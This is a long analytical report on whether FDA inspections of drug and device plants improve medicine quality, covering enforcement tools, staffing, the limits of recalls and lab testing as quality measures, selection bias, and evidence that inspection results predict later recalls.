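# Do factory inspections and manufacturing-rule enforcement improve drug quality? The evidence, and what it implies for inspecting AI developers

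## How US drug plants are inspected and what can follow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the plants that make medicines for the American market, both in the US and abroad. These plants, which FDA calls "establishments", include any site that makes, packs or tests drugs or their ingredients. Investigators check that each plant follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules on how a firm must make, test and document a drug. The American version is called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), where "current" means that firms must keep their equipment and methods up to date. Most of the text of the CGMP rules dates from 1978, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes them as a minimum.

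When an inspection finds serious problems, FDA can publish a warning, hold the plant's products at the border, refuse to approve new drugs from that plant or go to court. It is hard to establish whether this gives patients better medicines, because people confuse three claims: that inspectors find problems, that their findings predict later problems, and that their visits reduce problems. The first two could be true even if inspections did nothing to reduce problems.

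### Why inspectors look at the process as well as the product

A patient usually cannot see, smell or feel that a medicine is defective. The manufacturer can test the finished product in a laboratory, but this reveals less than one might expect.

Take a large batch of injectable vials in which one vial in a thousand carries bacteria, and suppose the firm tests 20 vials picked at random. Each vial has a 0.999 chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 are clean and the batch passes is

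0.999^20 ≈ 0.98

or about 98%. If the batch holds 100,000 vials, some 100 contaminated ones then go out to hospitals with a passing test behind them. Prince, in *USP Sterility Test*, tabulates the same risk and arrives at the same figure. With ten times as much contamination, one vial in a hundred, the batch still passes about 82% of the time. And the calculation flatters the test, since it assumes that bacteria in a tested vial always show up.

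Testing more vials raises the chance of detection only slowly. To have a 95% chance of catching a batch in which one vial in a thousand is contaminated, the firm would need to test about 3,000 vials, and each test uses up the vial. FDA acknowledged in its 2012 rule on sterility testing that nobody can demonstrate the absolute sterility of a lot without destroying every article in it. The European Pharmacopoeia, Europe's official book of drug standards, likewise states that a pass means only that the test found no organism in that sample under those conditions (quoted in *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing*, 2022).

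Tablets have the same problem. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a firm that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were bad, the batch would contain 2,000 bad tablets, but the sample would include none of them about nine times in ten.

The rules therefore also cover the manufacturing process, requiring sound raw materials, calibrated equipment, trained staff, written procedures and an investigation whenever something deviates. Some hazards are much easier to stop at that stage. Diethylene glycol, a toxic industrial solvent, sometimes replaces a safe ingredient such as glycerin in cough syrup, and it caused deaths in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan in 2022 and 2023. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2025 draws the lesson that firms need to test every container of a high-risk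 ingredient rather than rely only on the supplier's certificate.

If a plant breaks the manufacturing rules, the law treats every drug it makes as "adulterated", whether or not anything is wrong with the drug. FDA says that a drug from a plant in violation may still meet its specifications, and it usually advises patients to keep taking it. A violation is therefore evidence about manufacturing conditions. How much it indicates about the drug itself is an empirical question that an inspection report cannot settle.

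### Three reasons for a visit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sorts FDA's drug inspections into three main types in *Drug Safety* (2024).

FDA conducts a preapproval inspection before it approves a new brand-name or generic drug. Investigators check that the data in the application are genuine and that the plant can make the product as described in the application. FDA may skip the inspection if the plant has already had a satisfactory one for a similar or more complex product.

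A surveillance inspection is a routine visit to a plant whose drugs are already on sale. Inspectors look at systems that serve many products at once: materials, quality control, production, facilities and equipment, packaging and labelling, and the laboratory. FDA organised inspections this way partly because it lacked the resources to audit every aspect of CGMP at every visit, as it admitted in an older version of its inspection programme. Each inspection therefore covers only a sample of a plant's practices.

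A for-cause inspection follows a signal, such as a complaint, a defect report or an earlier violation. In December 2022 FDA began investigating an outbreak of antibiotic-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops, in which some patients lost vision or died. Its investigators inspected the plant and found, among other things, that staff had not followed procedures to prevent microbial contamination. The inspection helped explain the infections, but patients had already been harmed. For-cause inspections are a small minority. Across drugs and medical devices, FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 355 for-cause and 3,377 surveillance inspections in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

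### From the risk list to the verdict

Until 2005 FDA chose domestic plants for routine visits mainly by the calendar, one visit every two years. It then moved to a statistical ranking, and in 2012 Congress replaced the fixed interval with a risk-based schedule for American and foreign plants alike. FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018) sets out how the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), the agency's drug division, now does the ranking. Each plant receives a risk score built from:

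- the type of site, the time since its last surveillance inspection, and its compliance history and that of its country or region;
- what trusted foreign regulators found there;
- how many patients its drugs reach;
- hazard signals, including recalls and defect reports;
- the inherent risk of the product, for instance whether it must be sterile and how narrow the gap is between an effective and a harmful dose.

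Some of these factors are based on data and others on expert judgement. Two rules override the score. A plant that has never had a surveillance inspection goes on the list. A plant that failed its last inspection, or that is under a border restriction, comes off the routine list because FDA handles its reinspection as enforcement.

The way FDA chooses which plants to inspect makes it hard to measure what inspections achieve. Recalls and defect reports raise a plant's priority, while Miller and Zeta, two senior FDA officials, write in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that stable operations and a good record may justify a lower one. The plants FDA inspects therefore differ from the others before the inspection. Researchers call this problem selection, and anyone who ignored it could easily conclude that inspections cause recalls.

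Ivy Sweeney, a deputy director in FDA's drug inspectorate, described the usual course of an inspection to an industry conference (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official*). Investigators arrive during working hours, ask for the most responsible person on site, and present their credentials with Form 482, the notice of inspection. They examine the production floor, review procedures and records, and meet the firm at the end of each day to discuss what they have seen. If they have objectionable conditions to report, they list them on Form 483 and leave it with the firm when they finish.

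Most entries on a Form 483 concern how the firm runs the plant. FDA highlights three common citations that led it to withhold approvals: the firm had not thoroughly investigated discrepancies or failed batches, its quality control unit had not written down or followed its own procedures, or its controls against microbial contamination were inadequate.

A firm that receives a Form 483 can reply with explanations and promises of repair before FDA places the inspection in one of three classes. No action indicated (NAI) means investigators found no deficiencies or only insignificant ones. Voluntary action indicated (VAI) means they found deficiencies but FDA is not prepared to take regulatory action, so any correction is up to the firm. Official action indicated (OAI), the worst result, means the deficiencies are serious enough to warrant regulatory action. If the violations look significant,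 FDA first marks the inspection as potentially OAI and decides after evaluating the firm's reply. The final class therefore reflects both the state of the plant and how well the firm replied, which complicates any study that uses it as a measure of the plant.

In fiscal 2025, 22% of inspections ended as NAI, 60% as VAI and 18% as OAI. These shares are hard to reconcile with the statement in FDA's *Facts* that most inspected companies are fully compliant, unless that includes companies rated VAI. A rising OAI share is poor evidence that factories are getting worse, because the share also depends on which kinds of inspection FDA carries out. GAO found that it rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021, although the number of OAI results did not increase. During the pandemic, FDA had postponed most routine inspections but kept many of the for-cause ones, which are more likely to find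 deficiencies.

### What FDA can do after a bad inspection

The most common public step is a warning letter, a notice that a firm has significantly violated the rules and must fix the violations. FDA sent 105 of these letters to human drug plants in fiscal 2024, the most in five years (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA’s drug quality report notes ‘significant’ uptick in inspections since pandemic*).

For a foreign firm, an import alert is more serious, because it lets FDA hold the firm's products at the border without physically examining them. Claud and Schwartz (2025) report in *Somewhere in Time* that import alerts affected 75 plants in fiscal 2024. FDA can issue an alert without visiting the plant, because since 2012 it has had the power to demand a plant's records. Eglovitch notes that these requests led to more than 60% of the quality-related additions to the import alert lists in fiscal 2024, either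 because the records revealed deficiencies or because the firm never answered.

FDA can also withhold approval. It looked at nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that needed a plant assessment, and by May 2026 it had turned back 12% of them, roughly 1,200, over concerns about the plant. In more than half of those cases, the plant already had an OAI or potential OAI label when the firm applied. FDA says many of the refusals were avoidable because the applicant could have named a compliant plant. Withholding approval affects new drugs and proposed changes to approved ones, but not the drugs a plant already ships.

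FDA's most severe option is to go to court. It can ask for a seizure order, which lets federal officials take possession of adulterated drugs, or an injunction, which orders the firm to stop violating the rules. Injunctions often also require repairs, better sanitation, extra testing and staff training. FDA can seek either order without direct evidence that a drug is defective. It can also bring criminal cases and seek fines or jail.

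Recalls, which remove or correct products already on the market, are different because the firm usually carries them out itself. FDA grades them from Class I, for the most dangerous products, to Class III. FDA says it cannot force a company to recall a drug, but companies usually agree to, and if one refuses, FDA can warn the public and seize the product.

### How many plants, and how many people to visit them

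In January 2024 FDA listed 4,743 plants as subject to inspection, 2,763 of them abroad. GAO counted 1,671 drug inspections in fiscal 2019 and 1,065 in fiscal 2023, a fall of 36%. Even if no plant was inspected twice in fiscal 2023, FDA inspected fewer than one in four that year.

Later figures come from FDA's yearly quality reports, which leave out preapproval visits, so the two series have separate columns. In the second column, the 2019 figure is the one Claud and Schwartz give for comparison, and the 2022 to 2024 figures are from Eglovitch.

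| Fiscal year | All drug inspections | Surveillance and for-cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,671 | over 1,300 |
| 2020 | 750 | – |
| 2021 | 365 | – |
| 2022 | 763 | 522 |
| 2023 | 1,065 | 766 |
| 2024 | – | 972 |
| 2025 | – | 1,248 |

By 2025, FDA had nearly returned to its pre-pandemic volume of quality inspections. Almost all of that year's increase was in the US, where inspections rose from 432 to 702. Inspections abroad rose from 540 to 546. The number of plants has become harder to compare with earlier years because FDA's current list of 5,953 sites includes 1,704 that make medical gases such as oxygen, and earlier reports did not count them. In fiscal 2023, FDA also accepted almost 200 reports from European regulators in place of its own inspections.

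Staffing has been the tighter constraint. The general pool of investigators, who carry out most drug inspections, has about 230 authorised posts, and its vacancy rate rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024. The main problem was keeping investigators. From the start of fiscal 2022, FDA hired 105 into the pool and lost 105. Annual turnover was 22% in both 2022 and 2023, more than twice the rate of the office that employed them. Most of those who left took other jobs at FDA with the same or better pay and less travel. Investigators can spend up to three-quarters of their time travelling, and officials told GAO of one who travelled for 41 hours to reach a Monday inspection in China.

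Turnover also leaves FDA with less experienced investigators. As of May 2024, about 63% had joined within the previous five years. New recruits complete fewer inspections, and training them slows down veterans. Inexperience probably also affects what investigators notice, but GAO's figures cover the number of inspections FDA completes, not their quality.

In 2025 the government cut around 170 workers from FDA's inspections office, according to CBS News' *FDA planning for fewer food and drug inspections due to layoffs*. The layoffs fell on support staff, but inspectors told ProPublica that the loss had slowed critical investigations. The number of inspections still rose that year, though the count doesn't show whether they became less thorough. In March 2026 Sweeney said the drug inspectorate had just over 200 people, with perhaps 45 more to come. GAO still lists its 2024 recommendation on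 retaining investigators as open. The agency as a whole had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

FDA has also begun doing one-day assessments of lower-risk sites so that its staff can inspect more sites. It had completed about 46 by late April, across food, drugs and other products, and most ended as "no action indicated" (NAI) (FDA, 2026). If the practice spreads, the number of inspections will rise and the share with bad results will probably fall, even if no factory changes.

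### Four routes from an inspection to a better drug

An inspection can affect a medicine only indirectly, and there are four plausible ways it could do so. They leave different traces in the data, so a study can easily test one and miss another.

The most immediate effect of an inspection is to find defects that have already reached the product, which the firm then pulls from the market. GAO mentions an inspection that identified possible cross-contamination and led to a recall of several products. Such recalls benefit patients but make the recall figures worse. This is a detection effect, a rise in recorded defects that comes from looking harder and not from worse manufacturing. A jump in recalls just after an inspection may therefore be a sign that the inspection worked.

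Forcing correction takes longer to work. The plant repairs what investigators cited and should then produce fewer defects in later years. This works only if the cited deficiency causes defects, rather than being a gap in the paperwork, and if the repair lasts. "Forcing" also overstates what happens after most visits, since 60% end in VAI, where the firm decides what to fix. Some correction may happen without force, because investigators offer advice on site and FDA lists such input among the aims of surveillance.

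The threat of inspection can deter neglect even at plants that nobody is visiting. A manager who expects an inspection keeps the clean room in order beforehand, and how much effort that is worth depends on how likely a visit seems and how serious the consequences of a bad result would be. At the 2023 pace, the average plant could expect an FDA visit about once every four and a half years, although a high-risk plant could expect one sooner. Of the ways inspection can improve quality, deterrence is the hardest to observe. If the threat of inspection improves every plant, a comparison of inspected with uninspected plants will show little difference even though the programme is working.

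Excluding bad plants raises the average quality of the drugs patients receive, even if no factory improves. Import alerts and injunctions block products already on sale, while withheld approvals block products that haven't reached the market. The benefit depends on FDA picking the right plants, so it matters whether an OAI result predicts poor drug quality. The benefit also depends on other manufacturers filling the gap, because patients who can't get their drug aren't helped by a higher average.

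## Ways to measure drug quality, and what each one misses

No one counts the defective medicines that reach American patients, so researchers studying whether inspections work rely on records that firms, doctors, regulators and laboratories make for other purposes. These records depend on both how bad the drugs are and how hard someone looked for problems.

### Recalls

Recall counts leave out every defective batch that nobody noticed, because manufacturers usually start recalls themselves after finding a fault or hearing about one from the FDA or a customer.

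Recall counts also include batches in which nobody found a defect. Eglovitch reports that in fiscal 2024, 31% of recalls were for microbial contamination and 20% for foreign particles, but another 28% were for "sterility assurance". A firm that recalls a drug for that reason may never have found a contaminated vial. It recalls the drug because it cannot show that its process kept the vials sterile, often after an investigator has pointed this out.

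The trend depends on whether one counts recalls or the products recalled. Firms carried out 260 recalls in fiscal 2024, 15% more than the year before, according to the trade magazine The Medicine Maker, but these covered 421 products, the fewest in five years. Unusual products can also inflate the totals. Recalls rose from about 300 in fiscal 2019 to nearly 800 in fiscal 2021. The trade summary *Pharmaceutical Industry* attributes the rise in the most dangerous class mainly to products such as hand sanitisers containing methanol and sunscreens containing benzene, a carcinogen, so that rise is weak evidence about the plants that make prescription tablets.

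Repeated recalls can be a sign of poor manufacturing or of good monitoring. The Indian company Sun Pharma has recalled its version of the antidepressant bupropion at least six times since 2016 because the tablets did not dissolve correctly. ProPublica presents the recalls as a warning that FDA should have followed up with its own tests. Douglas Throckmorton, a former deputy director of FDA's drug division, told ProPublica that they could equally show a manufacturer doing the monitoring it should. We can't tell which is right from the recalls alone, because they show how many bad batches Sun caught but not how many it made.

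### How recalls can rise while defects fall

Any study that counts recalls risks mistaking an improvement in drug quality for a decline. Suppose a hypothetical plant ships 10 defective batches a year and later catches 20% of them, so it recalls 2. After an inspection, the plant repairs some equipment and improves its monitoring. It now ships only 6 defective batches a year but catches half of them, so recalls rise to 3.

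| | Before the visit | After the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Defective batches shipped | 10 | 6 |
| Share caught | 20% | 50% |
| Recalls | 2 | 3 |
| Defective batches never recalled | 8 | 3 |

Recalls rise by half while defects fall by 40%. The number of bad batches that stay on the market falls even further, from 8 to 3. A researcher who saw only the recall row would conclude that the inspection had made the plant worse.

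Following the plant for longer helps only if the extra detection is temporary. If investigators only exposed a backlog of old problems, recalls should jump and then drop. But if the plant keeps its better monitoring, as one would hope, it continues to recall 3 batches a year and looks permanently worse than before.

A plant can also have few recalls because it destroyed the records that would have prompted them. *Substandard Generic Drugs* (Schulman and Kellermann, 2026), an opinion article in the New England Journal of Medicine, describes a 2023 inspection that found employees of Intas Pharmaceuticals in India had poured acid over quality documents to keep them from being reviewed.

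### Defect reports to FDA

A firm with an approved drug must tell FDA about any significant quality problem in the marketed product within three working days, by filing a field alert report. For biological products, such as antibodies, the firm has 45 days and files a different form. Patients, pharmacists and doctors can voluntarily report problems through FDA's MedWatch programme. In fiscal 2025 FDA received 4,059 new field alerts, 297 reports on biological products and 12,276 MedWatch reports about quality.

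Field alerts can pick up problems that never lead to a recall, but the totals mix trivial faults with dangerous ones. Packaging accounted for 35% of alerts and contamination or lack of sterility for 13%. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025 the total rose by 4% and reports of labelling faults rose by 68%, while reports of contamination and sterility problems fell by 20%. Anyone using the total as a quality score would conclude that drugs had become slightly worse and miss the drop in the most worrying category. The 4% increase also depends on a correction. FDA first published 3,515 field alerts for fiscal 2024 and later raised that to 3,904. Against the original figure, the increase would have been 15%.

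Complaints from the public depend on what people can notice, and a patient can easily notice a jammed injector but not a weak tablet. Generics make up more than 90% of American prescriptions but only 13.5% of the MedWatch quality reports, probably in large part because 41% of those reports concern devices, mostly ones supplied with injections and kits.

A lack of field alerts is harder to interpret. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that 49.1% of 1,143 eligible firms filed none from fiscal 2018 to 2021. These firms tended to be foreign, to make non-sterile products or to hold few approvals, so some may have had nothing to report. But FDA regards filing as a sign of a healthy quality system, reasoning that a well-run firm looks for problems and reports them.

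Some evidence counts against reading field alerts that way. FDA tested 252 samples of hard-to-make tablets and capsules from 46 firms, then counted the field alerts for those products over the next three years. Manufacturers whose tablets dissolved more consistently than the median filed 0.22 alerts on average, and the rest filed 2.1. So more alerts did go with less consistent manufacturing. Both views can be right. Among firms that report honestly, a high count probably means more defects, while a count of zero may mean that a plant has few defects or that it doesn't report them.

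### Adverse event reports

When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, the patient or a doctor can report it to FDA, and drug companies must pass on serious cases they hear of. Of all the measures, these reports come closest to measuring harm, which is what people care about, but they are also the hardest to trace to the factory. The illness may come from the disease, another drug or the medicine's normal side effects, and the person reporting rarely has the means to test the pill.

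The reports are sometimes right. Patients who switched to a version of bupropion sold by Teva described headaches, anxiety and in some cases suicidal thoughts, and in 2007 the drug-safety campaigner Joe Graedon urged FDA to investigate. Five years later, after sponsoring its own study, FDA announced that the product was not equivalent to the brand, and Teva withdrew it. But raw counts are nearly useless for comparing manufacturers without knowing how many patients used each firm's version. FDA has received thousands of complaints about generic bupropion and metoprolol, a heart drug, according to ProPublica, but about 6 million and 15 million Americans take them, respectively. A careful study therefore compares equivalent products, as Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) did for generics made in India and the US.

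These reports miss almost all harms that take years to appear. From 2018, manufacturers recalled several blood-pressure drugs, including valsartan, because they contained nitrosamines, which can cause cancer. FDA estimated that the most contaminated valsartan would cause one extra cancer for about every 8,000 people who took it for four years. Its European counterpart estimated closer to one in 3,000. *Price and Quality in the Generic Pharmaceutical Market* (Teasdale, Light and Schulman, 2022) applies both estimates to 12 million recalled bottles. If a bottle lasts a month, that is 250,000 four-year courses, and dividing by 8,000 and by 3,000 gives the paper's range of 31 to 83 cancers. No reporting system would pick those out from the cancers that people on blood-pressure drugs develop anyway.

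Even the death count from an acute poisoning can be uncertain. The same article puts American deaths from adulterated heparin, a blood thinner, at 149 in 2008, while Schulman and Kellermann give 238, although Schulman helped write both.

### Shortages

Manufacturers must notify FDA when they expect an interruption in the supply of an important medicine, and FDA publishes a list of drugs in shortage. Unlike the other measures, this list shows whether patients can get a drug at all. Quality problems often cause shortages, but whether a plant's failure leads to one depends on how many other plants make the drug, so the list can miss failures when there are many suppliers. An Intas plant that failed its 2023 inspection was one of only two suppliers of the cancer drug cisplatin to the US, and a shortage of several months followed.

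A regulator can also keep a drug off the shortage list by tolerating doubtful quality. When FDA barred two Intas factories from shipping to the US in 2023, partly because workers had manipulated test records, it exempted the company's bupropion. FDA uses such exemptions to avoid shortages, so a year with few shortages may reflect lenient enforcement.

Prescription data show supply in more detail. Using records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, Teasdale, Light and Schulman compared the class of blood-pressure drugs affected by the nitrosamine recalls with ACE inhibitors, a similar class that was unaffected. From early 2018 to early 2021, prices in the affected class rose by 7% and the number of prescriptions filled rose by 156%. For ACE inhibitors, the increases were 13% and 64%. They conclude that the recalls did not reduce access. That seems fair for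 the class as a whole, but the totals would not show patients who could not get valsartan and had to switch to another drug in the class.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that better drugs are already available at the same price. Its data cannot show this, because the study tested no drugs and assumed that the products left on the market were cleaner. One author, David Light, is chief executive and part-owner of Valisure, a commercial laboratory that tests medicines.

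### Laboratory tests of marketed drugs

Buying a medicine and testing it avoids most of these problems, because the result doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer or a patient noticed anything wrong. But different testers report failure rates from zero to more than half.

| Tester and products | Number tested | Failed or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FDA: hard-to-make tablets and capsules, collected by the end of 2015 | 252 samples | 0 |
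| FDA: all programmes, fiscal 2022 | 1,552 samples | 57.5% |
| FDA: quality surveillance, 2018 to 2024 | under 650 tests | about 6% |
| FDA: aerosol sunscreens, antiperspirants and similar, for benzene | 189 products | 0 |
| FDA: cough, cold and allergy medicines, for toxic solvents | over 160 products | 0 |
| FDA: acne treatments, for benzene | 95 products | 6 products |
| Valisure, for the US military: 25 medicines | 359 supplier–drug pairs | 15% "red" |
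| Valisure, for ProPublica: 3 medicines | 11 samples | 2 samples |

The 57.5% failure rate is the most misleading figure, because FDA chose samples it already suspected. It looks like a collapse in quality next to the rates RAPS gives for the two preceding years, 16% and 35%. The breakdown in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of active pharmaceutical ingredients made overseas* shows that 592 of the 892 failures were imported samples and 228 were COVID-19 products, many of them hand sanitisers. In the programme that checks ordinary drug quality, 9 of 66 samples failed. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, FDA's drug division cautions that the overall figure does not represent marketed drugs.

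FDA says it targets its testing because no single entity can test 140,000 drug products. In *CDER's Drug Quality Sampling and Testing program*, it says the more targeted approach, which began in 2018, has helped it find more substandard products each year. Targeting is a sensible way to catch bad drugs, but it's a poor way to learn how common they are or whether they are becoming more common, because the failure rate changes whenever FDA changes which drugs it suspects. Between 2003 and 2013, before the switch, FDA tested nearly 4,000 samples and about 1.1% failed.

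FDA picked the 252 tablets and capsules because such products had a history of quality problems, so it is reassuring that all of them passed. Zero failures in a random sample of that size would make a true failure rate above about 1.2% unlikely, but this sample was not random. FDA's investigators also took most of the drugs directly from manufacturers or import shipments, before they had spent months in a warehouse or pharmacy. The tests covered only the dose in each unit and how the drug dissolved, so they would have missed a carcinogen.

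Pass-or-fail results also don't show how much the passing products differ. In the same survey, 11 manufacturers had products that dissolved less consistently than a common industrial benchmark requires, and four of those manufacturers later received warning letters over the reliability of their data.

FDA has hardly any test results for most individual drugs. From 2018 to 2024 it reported two surveillance tests of metoprolol and seven of bupropion, although dozens of companies had approval to sell them.

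### The outside tests and FDA's objections

Valisure has produced much of the outside evidence. For the military project, it bought drugs from wholesalers and measured carcinogens, toxic elements, bacterial toxins, dose and dissolution. An expert panel turned the results into green, yellow and red ratings, and other laboratories retested samples that seemed to warrant a red rating. *Poisoned Pills*, Clark-Joseph's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee, reports that 72% of the 359 supplier–drug pairs were green and 15% red.

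Schulman and Kellermann report results for 13 medicines from the same project, in which 35 of 228 products (15.4%) were red. Because the two figures come from one project, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The red share varied widely by drug. It was 4 of 12 versions for tacrolimus, which prevents rejection of transplanted organs, 5 of 26 for bupropion, and none of 7 for magnesium sulfate.

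Valisure sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Clark-Joseph co-founded the company, and Light leads the project for it. Clark-Joseph's one request to the senators was that they support a bill that would build such scores into military purchasing. The retests by other laboratories guard against measurement error, but they don't test whether the cutoff for "red" is sound. The panel chose that cutoff using a scoring method its own members had published. Schulman and Kellermann also cite tests of methylphenidate, used for attention disorders, in which 7 of 15 products exceeded FDA's limit for nitrosamines. They call the tests independent, but Light co-wrote that study too.

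A drug with a red rating can still be legal. Valisure says in its summary that the project is not intended to measure clinical effectiveness or compliance with FDA's rules. Some products were rated red because they dissolved too fast or too slowly, but a generic can dissolve differently from the brand and still meet its approved specification. The 15% and FDA's 6% are therefore failure rates against different standards, and the difference between them doesn't measure how many bad drugs FDA misses.

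FDA's main objection to outside screening is about the methods used. The agency's own testing programme uses the official pharmacopoeia's tests, the firm's tests or others that FDA has validated, meaning shown to give accurate results for the product in question. FDA (2025) warns that unvalidated methods can greatly overstate how much of a contaminant a product contains. Generics Bulletin's *Non-Compendial Product Quality Screening Draws US FDA's Criticism* reports that agency officials at an industry meeting called outside screening with substandard methods worse than pointless.

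FDA's tests of acne products partly support its complaint about outside laboratories' methods. *FDA Contradicts Benzene Class Actions, Highlighting Risks of Third-Party Lab Testing* (Turow, 2025), written for the law firm Skadden, recounts that Valisure petitioned FDA in March 2024 to recall products containing benzoyl peroxide, claiming that the ingredient breaks down into benzene. FDA then tested 95 products, including every product outside laboratories had flagged that FDA could still buy. Six had elevated benzene, and more than 90% had very little or none detectable. FDA says the outside tests had found more contaminated products. But those tests prompted FDA's own, and the makers of the six products recalled them.

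The agency's other objection is weaker because it doesn't address whether the results are correct. When military officers presented their plan in June 2023, an FDA official said that the Defense Department's concerns could "undermine confidence in the drug supply", according to a transcript ProPublica obtained. That may be a reason to publish the results carefully.

The University of Kentucky's hospital pharmacy, which has no testing business to promote, has also found irregularities. Since 2020 it has screened samples of about 350 medicines by comparing their chemical fingerprints from batch to batch. About 10% of the medicines failed the first screen. The chemist in charge cleared some on a second look and reported 20 to FDA. A changed fingerprint may be harmless, so the screen is better at finding products worth testing than at measuring how many are defective.

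### Do drugs from plants in good standing fail too?

According to Claud and Schwartz, 93% of the plants on FDA's list at the end of fiscal 2024 had NAI or VAI, the two better results, as their latest classification. If every red product in the military project came from the other 7%, those plants would have to supply more than 14% of the products tested. Some red products therefore probably came from plants classified NAI or VAI. This inference is rough, since plants differ greatly in output and red is not a legal category. Matching each product's rating to its plant's latest inspection would be far better, but neither Clark-Joseph nor Schulman and Kellermann do it.

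The reverse does occur. After barring the factory that made Intas's bupropion, FDA tested the drug once, and it passed. In a later test by ProPublica, it dissolved more slowly than the brand-name version. Intas disputes that this indicates a problem.

More basically, a well-run plant can make drugs that fail because the approved design is faulty. If an acne cream's formula produces benzene as it ages, the cream will do so even when the factory makes it correctly. Laboratory tests catch such failures, but inspections mostly don't, because they check whether the plant makes the drug properly. Even a perfect inspection programme would therefore leave some failures in the data.

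### Comparing plants fairly

Even a perfect measure of quality would not show what inspections achieve, because FDA does not choose plants at random. In a hypothetical group of 200 plants, 100 troubled ones would each have 4 recalls a year without an inspection, and 100 sound ones would each have 1. Detection stays constant, and an inspection cuts a plant's recalls by a quarter. FDA focuses on the troubled plants, inspecting 80 of them and 20 of the sound ones.

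The inspected plants then average (80 × 3 + 20 × 0.75) / 100 = 2.55 recalls, and the uninspected plants average (20 × 4 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.6. The inspected plants have about 60% more recalls, even though every inspection reduced recalls.

Comparing troubled plants only with other troubled plants would fix this, and researchers try to do so by matching plants on product type, size and past recalls. But they cannot match on information they don't have, such as a former employee's tip that prompted FDA to inspect. Selection can also make inspections look more effective than they are. If FDA inspects a plant after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whether or not the inspection helped.

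An instrumental variable is a way around the problem. The researcher looks for something close to random that changes the inspection result but is otherwise unrelated to the plant's later quality. Suppose some investigators are stricter than others, and FDA assigns them without regard to plant quality. Strict investigators visit 100 plants and give 30 of them the worst rating, OAI. Lenient investigators visit 100 similar plants and give 10 of them the same rating. The following year, the first group has 90 recalls and the second has 100. Because the plants were alike to begin with, the 20 extra OAI ratings presumably prevented 10 recalls, or half a recall per rating.

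The calculation applies only to borderline plants, whose rating depended on which investigator inspected them, since a filthy plant would have failed with either one. The estimate will also be wrong if strict investigators affect quality in some other way, such as by giving better advice on site, because the method would attribute the effect of the advice to the rating. It also can't distinguish a change in quality from a change in detection. If a bad rating makes a plant search harder for its own defects, recalls may go up for that reason alone, even if FDA assigned investigators at random.

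## Whether inspection findings predict later recalls

Suppose the FDA inspects 200 plants and fails 100 of them. Over the next two years, the failed plants average 4 recalls each and the others average 1. The inspection results predicted recalls well, but the failed plants might have averaged 4 recalls even without being inspected. Now suppose the failed plants make thorough repairs after inspection and average only 1 recall each. The results no longer predict recalls, even though the inspections reduced them. How well inspection results predict recalls is therefore not evidence of whether inspections improve quality.

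FDA uses inspection results to choose which plants to visit and which to penalise, so those results need to predict later quality. If they didn't predict it at all, FDA would be penalising plants almost at random.

### The evidence from medical device plants

The most direct test comes from medical device plants, not drug plants. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, matched 4,767 FDA inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants. FDA grades device plants on the same scale as drug plants, from "no action indicated" (NAI) to "official action indicated" (OAI).

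The study uses a Cox model, a standard tool for analysing the time until an event. It estimates a plant's hazard, roughly its chance of having a recall at a given moment:

hazard at time t = baseline hazard at time t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the plant or the inspection, and the researchers estimated each weight b from the data. If a good result has a weight of −0.37, it multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.37), or about 0.69, which lowers it by 31%. Because one plant can have many recalls, they used a version of the model that allows repeated events.

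They also adjusted for the plant's recent recalls, the number of products it made, how risky those products were, the reason for the visit and the firm that owned the plant. The adjustment for recent recalls matters most because FDA already knows about those recalls, so an inspection result is useful only if it adds information beyond them.

Inspection results helped predict later recalls only when the investigator was new to the plant. On an investigator's first visit, a good result was associated with a 31% lower risk of a later recall than a bad one, according to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017). By the second visit, the relationship had disappeared. The risk of a recall also rose with each return visit by the same investigator, whatever the result.

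| Investigator's visit to that plant | Inspections | Recall hazard compared with a first visit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | – |
| Second | 1,285 | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 57% higher |
| Fourth or later | 114 | – |

"Disappeared" is probably too strong. In one version of the model in the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, an NAI result has a weight of −0.31 and each further visit by the same investigator adds 0.16, so each return visit removes about half of the result's predictive value. There were far fewer second visits than first ones, which makes a weak relationship harder to detect. The 57% figure is based on even fewer inspections.

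Inspection outcomes still predicted recalls when the researchers analyzed routine surveillance inspections and compliance inspections separately. An NAI outcome was associated with a recall hazard about 26% lower than an OAI outcome among surveillance inspections, and about 39% lower among compliance inspections.

Differences of this size help rank plants, but they don't separate safe plants from dangerous ones. About 16% of the results in the data were OAI, 39% VAI and 45% NAI. If we apply the appendix's weights to those shares and treat the plants as otherwise alike, OAI plants account for only about a fifth of recalls, so most recalls would still have happened if FDA had shut every OAI plant. The study also provides little evidence about the most dangerous failures, since only 80 of its recalls were Class I.

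### Why might a familiar investigator go with more recalls?

Siemsen's explanation is that managers and a returning investigator get used to each other, which lets the plant relax its standards. But the link between repeat visits and recalls could also arise because FDA sends the same investigators back to troubled plants, even if familiarity does no harm.

A plant's recent recalls and previous inspection result did not predict whether it got a returning investigator, after adjustment for the plant's other characteristics. Plants making devices that needed FDA's strictest form of premarket approval got returning investigators more often, so the assignments weren't random. The main model adjusts for that difference, but it can't adjust for whatever an FDA supervisor knew and didn't record.

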